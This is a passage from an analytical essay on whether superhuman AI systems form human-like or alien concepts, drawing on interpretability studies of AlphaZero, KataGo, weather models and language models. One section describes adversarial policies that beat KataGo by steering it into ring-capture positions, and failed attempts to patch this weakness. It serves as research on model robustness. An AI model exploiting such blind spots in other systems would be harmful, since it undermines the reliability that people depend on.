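where P is the mind's power supply in watts and Δt is the time the step takes. The denominator is Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Li measures the length of a rule by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Li, a superintelligence with far more power could treat the motion of a trillion molecules as one meaningful step, while people would see only an opaque process. Li concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best possible, an observer with fixed abilities must understand the system less and less. All minds would still share abstract ideas such as basic logic, because even the weakest would have enough computing power to use them.

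The difficulty lies in the step from Landauer's minimum to a limit on description length. Li claims in the abstract to prove this limit but introduces it in the text as a postulate. Landauer's principle concerns how many bits a machine erases, and the length of a rule is a different quantity. Two rules for a memory of a billion bits show how far apart they can be (author's example):

- "Set every bit to zero" is a very short rule. It erases up to a billion bits, which takes at least 3 × 10^-12 joules at room temperature.
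- "Flip the bits at the positions on this list" is a rule of about a billion bits if the list is random. Applying it twice restores the original memory, so it erases nothing and has no minimum energy cost.

Under Landauer's principle, a long rule can therefore require no release of heat, even when a shorter rule requires a lot. The physicist Wojciech Zurek worked out a connection between heat and description length in 1989. A machine can compress a record reversibly before clearing it, so the least heat it must release depends on the length of the record's shortest description. But that result applies to the record being erased, not to the rule that determines the machine's next state.

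Even if the formula were correct, the limit would be far too high to explain what people cannot follow. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum allows 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Under Li's formula, a person could then take in a rule as long as a thousand trillion books in a one-second thought (author's arithmetic). Human understanding fails long before that because of how brains work.

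The argument still supports a more modest claim, that a system with more memory and faster processing can use longer rules. This shows that a finer-grained summary is possible, but not that it is more useful. Li also argues that the world is comprehensible because its large-scale behaviour follows stable laws that are largely independent of microscopic detail. If so, tracking a trillion molecules would hardly improve predictions of large-scale events, and a more capable system would have little reason to do it. More energy would not make the molecules predictable either, given how fast small measurement errors grew in the atom-by-atom example.

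Li's main example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake. But AlphaGo and Lee saw the same 361 points, and a Go board has no finer detail that only a machine could detect. So if the reasons for the move were foreign to people, it wasn't because AlphaGo described the board more finely.

### Crisp but alien concepts

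In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported that Olah expected something different. At the time, Olah led an OpenAI team that studied the internals of neural networks. Hubinger stressed that the account was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

On this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled versions. Still more capable models have clearer concepts. Olah had found, for instance, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

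Only the middle of this story has been observed, in image classifiers, and the rest is a forecast. On that forecast, a concept can sit at a sharp corner of the curve, and so be crisp, without being one that people have. The case for shared scales tends to combine these two properties. In some fields people might, like the muddled models, lack the capacity for the concept that fits. A more capable system would then have clearer concepts than people do, but people would still find it hard to follow.

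Olah hoped that researchers might use an AI model as a microscope, learning about the world by examining what the model had learned. His forecast implies that this would work best with models around human level. Hubinger was more optimistic about later models, because people might have other AI systems to help interpret what they found.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has expressed stronger doubts. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth took this passage as a rejection of natural abstractions, and put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent. If Yudkowsky is right, he thought, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit into the AI system.

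In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky was more specific. He expected an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent where they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and the least on concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

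His three groups give a more useful forecast than a single verdict on whether AI thinking is alien. They also fit the argument from corners in the curve, since electrons are the same for every observer but how easy something is to understand varies between observers. An AI that has to predict people may still need a concept of what people find easy, but it would use that concept to model them rather than to manage its own work.

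Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an AI whose concepts nobody could translate would be unable to understand human books and equations, so it would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. A system that learns from human writing therefore has a reason to keep at least a working translation of human concepts, even if it also uses others.

### Senses, goals and means of action

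People who argue from budgets usually assume that all systems are trying to predict the same things. *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a game to show why this assumption matters. A player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of pixels and can switch the pixel under the cursor between black and white. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black one in the inner four-by-four square. If both have to use short programs, A is likely to divide the grid into top and bottom, and B into rim and centre.

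Both summaries reduce a pixel's position to a single bit, so they are equally coarse, but each is useless for the other system's goal. The rim has ten pixels in the top half and ten in the bottom, and the centre has eight in each. If A could use only whether a pixel was on the rim, it could score at most 18 points out of 36, the same as painting the whole grid black (author's arithmetic). A larger budget might let each system learn both divisions, but only one would be useful for its goal.

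A system's senses also affect which abstractions it forms. The essay compares two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Honeybees have a signal for flowers at a certain distance. People came to understand it only after years of study, and only because some of them wanted to.

The essay warns that if convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical systems think alike. The defender in the comments rejected most of these conditions. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once they had instruments to detect them. On this view, differences in senses and goals matter less as systems become more capable, because general ability requires nearly all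 the natural abstractions.

Contact with other minds tends to have the same effect. If A and B played on the same grid, each would have to learn the other's division to predict its moves. Superhuman systems that live among people would similarly have reason to understand human categories, though they would not necessarily use them to plan.

The essay also reports a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair for making the disagreement precise. Small changes in a system's goals might cause only small changes in its abstractions. In the pixel game, two goals that are equally simple to state lead to unrelated summaries, so this cannot hold for every measure of similarity. It might still hold for the goals systems actually have in a complicated world, but the essay's author knew of no work that had tested it.

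The available actions matter for a similar reason. A system that chooses among m actions needs at most log2 m bits to specify the right one, although it may need far more information to work out which one is right. An operator with a ten-setting dial needs about 3.3 bits per decision, while a system that opens or closes 1,000 valves independently needs 1,000 bits (author's arithmetic). Details that don't affect the operator's choice could each determine the position of a valve.

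A doctor who can only prescribe a drug may need little more than a patient's weight, age and diagnosis. A surgeon also needs to know where a blood vessel lies to within a millimetre, and a machine that could repair single cells could use information about the condition of each one. Superhuman systems will probably have finer instruments than people do for some tasks. There, the case for more detailed summaries is strong even if the systems have modest computing power.

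### Other uses for a larger budget

A system with more capacity does not have to use it for finer detail. Suppose a system in the clustered world has 40,000 bits. It could record the exact variant of 1,000 objects, which would remove 100,000 points of error, or only the clusters of 4,000 objects, which would remove 396,000 points (author's arithmetic). As long as there are other objects worth tracking, covering more of them removes almost four times as much error as describing fewer exactly.

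How much detail is worth recording also depends on what else the system could do with the memory. A system with spare memory and no other use for it would record the variants even for a gain of a thousandth of a point. If there are new objects to record as fast as the memory budget grows, the extra memory is better spent on them, and the summary stays as coarse as before. Once the system has covered everything relevant to its goals, it can use further memory for fine detail. A specialized system with a narrow task could therefore reach a very fine level of detail before a general one with a much larger budget.

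Longer horizons can favour coarser summaries than people use. In Simon's building, a forecast for tomorrow needed ten temperatures, but a forecast for next month needed only one. A system that plans over centuries might reason about whole populations or industries and rarely consider individual people. Its thinking would be less detailed than people's, but still foreign to most human purposes.

A system can also use extra capacity to store more concepts. There are about 5 × 10^300 ways to divide 1,000 clusters into two groups, and each division is coarser than the clusters. A large English dictionary has a few hundred thousand entries, so a system that stored 100 million useful categories would have English words for less than 1 per cent of them, even if every category were as coarse as "tree" or "storm" (author's arithmetic).

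Researchers would face different problems with these two kinds of foreignness. If a concept depends on distinguishing a billion variants, no person could hold it in mind, and any explanation would have to leave most of it out. A coarse but unfamiliar concept may be easy to explain once someone has found it. For instance, beginners can learn the odd-or-even rule for nim in a few minutes.

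## What existing superhuman systems show

Some programs already outperform the best people at particular tasks, and learned weather models outperform physics simulations on many measures. Researchers can look inside these systems, or study where they fail, to test whether they summarize and whether their summaries resemble ours. The two questions need separate evidence because a system might use a coarse summary that no person would think of.

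### Go programs that misjudge easy positions

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learns by playing against itself and, like AlphaZero, uses a neural network to guide its search. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so a full search of ten million positions would reach less than three moves ahead (author's arithmetic). KataGo therefore relies heavily on the network's evaluations.

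*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes positions where that judgement fails badly. KataGo forms a large ring of stones and then lets its opponent capture the whole ring. A program that loses to amateurs won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo by steering towards such positions. KataGo was using 4,096 search steps per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate already makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

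In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Its estimate barely changed when the ring went from safe to impossible to save, a difference that follows from the rules of Go. This suggests that the network's evaluation is lossy.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and clearly different in a few parts of layer 26. The network therefore detected the difference but did not use it correctly.

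Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, which stopped the original attack but not later versions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that KataGo's May 2024 version lost 56 per cent of games to a new opponent, even at 65,536 search steps per move. They also trained KataGo for nine rounds against opponents that kept adapting. The resulting version beat every one of those opponents except the latest, but lost 81 per cent of games to a new one at 512 steps per move. A network with a different architecture had the same weakness.

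Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the program meets only opponents with the same blind spot. If rings rarely decide those games, a summary that handles them badly barely affects results in training. Neglecting rare cases makes sense when a system has a limited budget, but an opponent can deliberately produce them often.

The failure also suggests that KataGo's summaries differ from ours. People find the different ring positions about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over reliably to others. Amateurs easily learn a concept that KataGo lacks, even though it is a much stronger player. This counts against the idea that more capable systems always acquire more of the useful human abstractions, at least within a single game.

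### Weather forecasts on a coarser grid

A weather model's level of detail is partly known, because its designers choose the spacing of its grid. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a neural network that learns from past weather records and produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Its grid spacing is 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometres at the equator (author's arithmetic). On 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, it did better than the most accurate operational systems that issue a single forecast, although ECMWF's physics model used a finer grid of 9 kilometres.

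ECMWF then developed its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, described in *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), it became operational in February 2025, and a version that produces 51 forecasts followed in July. It uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems.

*MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, describes AIFS as working in six-hour steps on the N320 grid, whose points are about 31 kilometres apart, with 13 vertical levels for its main outputs. The physics model has 9-kilometre spacing and 137 levels, and so about 125 times as many cells (author's arithmetic). Even so, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports errors in medium-range forecasts of wave height about 10 per cent below those of ECMWF's operational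 wave model, which gives roughly an extra day of warning.

A physics model has to calculate the weather at many intermediate moments to forecast it six hours ahead. AIFS learns to predict the overall result without those steps. Much of the detail in a physics simulation is therefore needed only to reach the forecast, and a forecaster with a good enough summary can do without it.

However, the resolution of AIFS reflects its training data as much as the weather. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which AIFS is mainly trained, also has a grid of about 31 kilometres. ECMWF produced ERA5 with a physics model, so AIFS depends on the kind of simulation it outperforms. *Beyond Resolution* describes efforts to train regional models to make kilometre-scale forecasts. If these are more accurate, finer detail still has value, as one would expect because air is turbulent.

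Scores based on average squared error can also favour blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, each equally likely (author's example). A forecast that names one town is right half the time and wrong about both towns otherwise, so its squared error, summed over the two towns, averages 1. A forecast of half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.5, so it scores better even though that outcome cannot happen. Some of learned models' advantage on such scores may come from this kind of hedging.

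Weather models provide little evidence about whether a system would choose human-like summaries, because people choose the grid and the variables, such as temperature, wind and pressure.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

A network trained on human writing, or on pictures that people have labelled, may contain human categories because its data did. Self-taught game players mostly avoid this problem. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games, so any human concepts inside it did not come from human games.

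In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from formulas in an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116. They then recorded the activity in one layer of the network and fitted a linear probe for each concept, which is a weighted sum of that activity chosen to match the concept's value as closely as possible. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.

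The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), scores probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average value. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² rose above 0.75 in the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 layers after 64,000 of a million training steps. Many concepts were hard to read from the board itself or from an untrained network, so training must have made them easier to read. A second training run gave similar results.

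The probes failed to find some concepts, many of them about pawns. Even when a probe finds a concept, AlphaZero may not use it, because the probe could be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. The swap test proposed earlier would help distinguish these cases, although changing a network's internal activity can put it into a state that it would never reach in play.

Chess also gives every player the same units. AlphaZero's input has a separate 8 × 8 grid for each kind of piece on each side, so it didn't have to learn to pick out knights or pawns. McGrath and colleagues' results support the idea that different minds build similar concepts from shared units, but they don't show that a system would divide raw sensory data into people, trees and storms.

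In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result for a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre, and found that probes recognized them with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, use increasingly alien representations.

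The deeper layers might instead encode the concepts in a form that these probes cannot read, or keep only the conclusions that follow from them. McGrath and colleagues also found some information that was easiest to read in early layers. The probes may also have had too few examples to learn from. Lomasov and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,500 labelled positions, and their most flexible probe did worst, scoring 57 to 67 per cent on standard chess. With enough examples, a more flexible probe should do at least as well as a simpler one.

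They also tested positions from Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions. The best probe's accuracy for knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They took this as a sign that the network memorizes patterns instead of understanding principles. But the network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so the drop shows little about the concepts a system uses in a game it plays well.

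### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a simple pattern of network activity that was stronger along the selected line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

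They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI system learned to play the relevant positions better after seeing examples of it. It was new if it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was absent from human games. Some such information probably exists, because in a comparison of 17,184 positions from each source, AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of independent patterns than human games in two of the network's last layers.

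In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions based on such concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and took a second test. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

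| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The average rose from 24 to about 47 per cent (author's arithmetic). With only four players, this result shows that such teaching can work but not how often it does. Practice may also account for part of the gain. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the players could have improved by getting used to its style without learning any particular concept.

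These concepts seem closer to the odd-or-even rule for nim than to a summary with a billion variants. Experts could learn from examples of them, even though the researchers found them hard to name without oversimplifying. The concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain positions with certain ideas, while AlphaZero forms its own associations.

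The study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. According to the preprint, the teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Some may have been too foreign to teach, and others may have been meaningless patterns that the method picked up by chance. The filter also used another AI system as the pupil, so its results do not show what people would fail to learn.

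### What language models inherit from their data

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. It needs some representation of "storm" to predict what comes after the word, whether or not storms are a natural unit of the world. Finding human categories inside a language model is therefore weak evidence for premise 5. Differences from human categories are more informative, because they appear even though training favors similarity.

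*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models balance compression against meaning. In its example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground remembers "big scary dog near kids", which saves memory but keeps what matters for deciding what to do. The paper found that models lean further towards compression than people do.

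By this measure, the models' categories are no finer than ours, even though the models have far larger memories. But the measure depends on how words cluster inside a model, and Shani and colleagues caution that it does not capture every aspect of human concepts. A detail that seems inefficient by this measure may be useful for something people do with the concept.

Another comparison uses reading speed, because people tend to slow down at unexpected words. A language model can estimate how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log2 p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. A word with a probability of one-half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand word has about 10 bits.

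In earlier studies, better language models usually predicted reading times more accurately. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that among larger models, the better ones predicted reading times less accurately. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of current size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and became less accurate with more training. The paper attributed this decline more to the amount of text than to model size.

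Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years, so the best match came at roughly ten times that amount (author's arithmetic). A model trained on far more text predicts rare names and phrases that surprise most readers. It could do this with the same categories as people and a better memory, so these studies show that predictions become less human with more data, but not that the underlying concepts do.

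### Whether different networks converge

If the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, networks with different designs and data should arrive at similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a "shared statistical model of reality" as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

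One way to measure this is to take 1,000 captioned pictures and use an image model to find each picture's ten nearest neighbours. A language model does the same for the captions, and the score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. For two unrelated models, the lists would overlap by about 1 per cent by chance (author's arithmetic). Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items, including the distances between them.

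Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that many such scores rise simply because networks get larger. For example, if each network describes 1,000 items with 1,000 independent numbers per item, a linear formula can convert one set of descriptions exactly into the other, even if both are random. A measure that allows any such formula would then give a perfect score (author's example).

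Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, then measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbours no longer showed the same convergence.

Other critics question what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus about this, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects Huh and colleagues' explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot establish what a representation is about. A signal that responds both to storms and to pictures of rough seas could stand for storms, rough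 seas or either. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

Even the agreement that survived doesn't show how finely the models divide the world. Two models can both place oaks next to beeches, even if one treats them all as trees and the other distinguishes a thousand kinds of oak (author's example). People also choose to photograph things that interest them and caption them at a familiar level of detail. Models trained on this material could converge because of those choices as well as because of the world itself.

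### Concepts a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find internal representations that Anthropic's Claude models can report in words. A Jacobian records how much each output would change after a small change in each internal value. Gurnee and colleagues call the reportable representations the J-space. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they lie in a band of middle layers.

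The model can use a concept in the J-space for many tasks. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. With the J-space blocked, Claude still held normal conversations but lost abilities that require more deliberate reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention changed what the model could do.

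For premise 5, the result suggests that a very capable system does some of its flexible reasoning with concepts that have human names. This is less surprising in a model that learned from human text. The method is also designed to find concepts that the model can verbalize, so an important representation with no convenient word could be missing from the J-space. Much of Claude's processing, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, takes place outside the J-space, and the J-space representations are smaller in magnitude than others.

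Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the technique is not limited to Claude. The cleanest version of the experiment would use a system that formed its concepts without human text. A language model trained without human text would have no human words to report, but a self-taught system could form its own concepts first and learn language afterwards. Researchers could then check which of its earlier concepts had convenient words (author's proposal).

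### Whether resemblance grows with ability

Olah expected concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability and more alien once they surpassed it. Two of the studies found a similar rise and fall. As AlphaZero became stronger, its internal activity first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely and then less closely. Language models matched human reading times best partway through their training.

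Neither pattern clearly tests his forecast. Stockfish 8's measure is a formula that programmers wrote for a weaker player, so AlphaZero may have moved away from it by judging threats better, in a way a grandmaster would recognize. Reading times measure expectations about the next word, not which categories a reader uses.

By contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement between networks about neighbours still increases with scale after Gröger and colleagues' correction. But networks could become more like one another while becoming less like people. To test Olah's forecast properly, researchers would need to choose a fixed set of human concepts and check whether increasingly capable systems that learned without human data use them.

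Even that experiment would cover only a small part of the range of possible budgets, because all present systems run far below the fundamental limits. One layer of AlphaZero's network holds 16,384 values, which take about half a million bits to store at 32 bits each. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could store about 2 × 10^19 times as much (author's arithmetic). If the useful grain changes in jumps, as in the clustered world, a system might keep human-like concepts through many budget increases and then abandon them at the next one.
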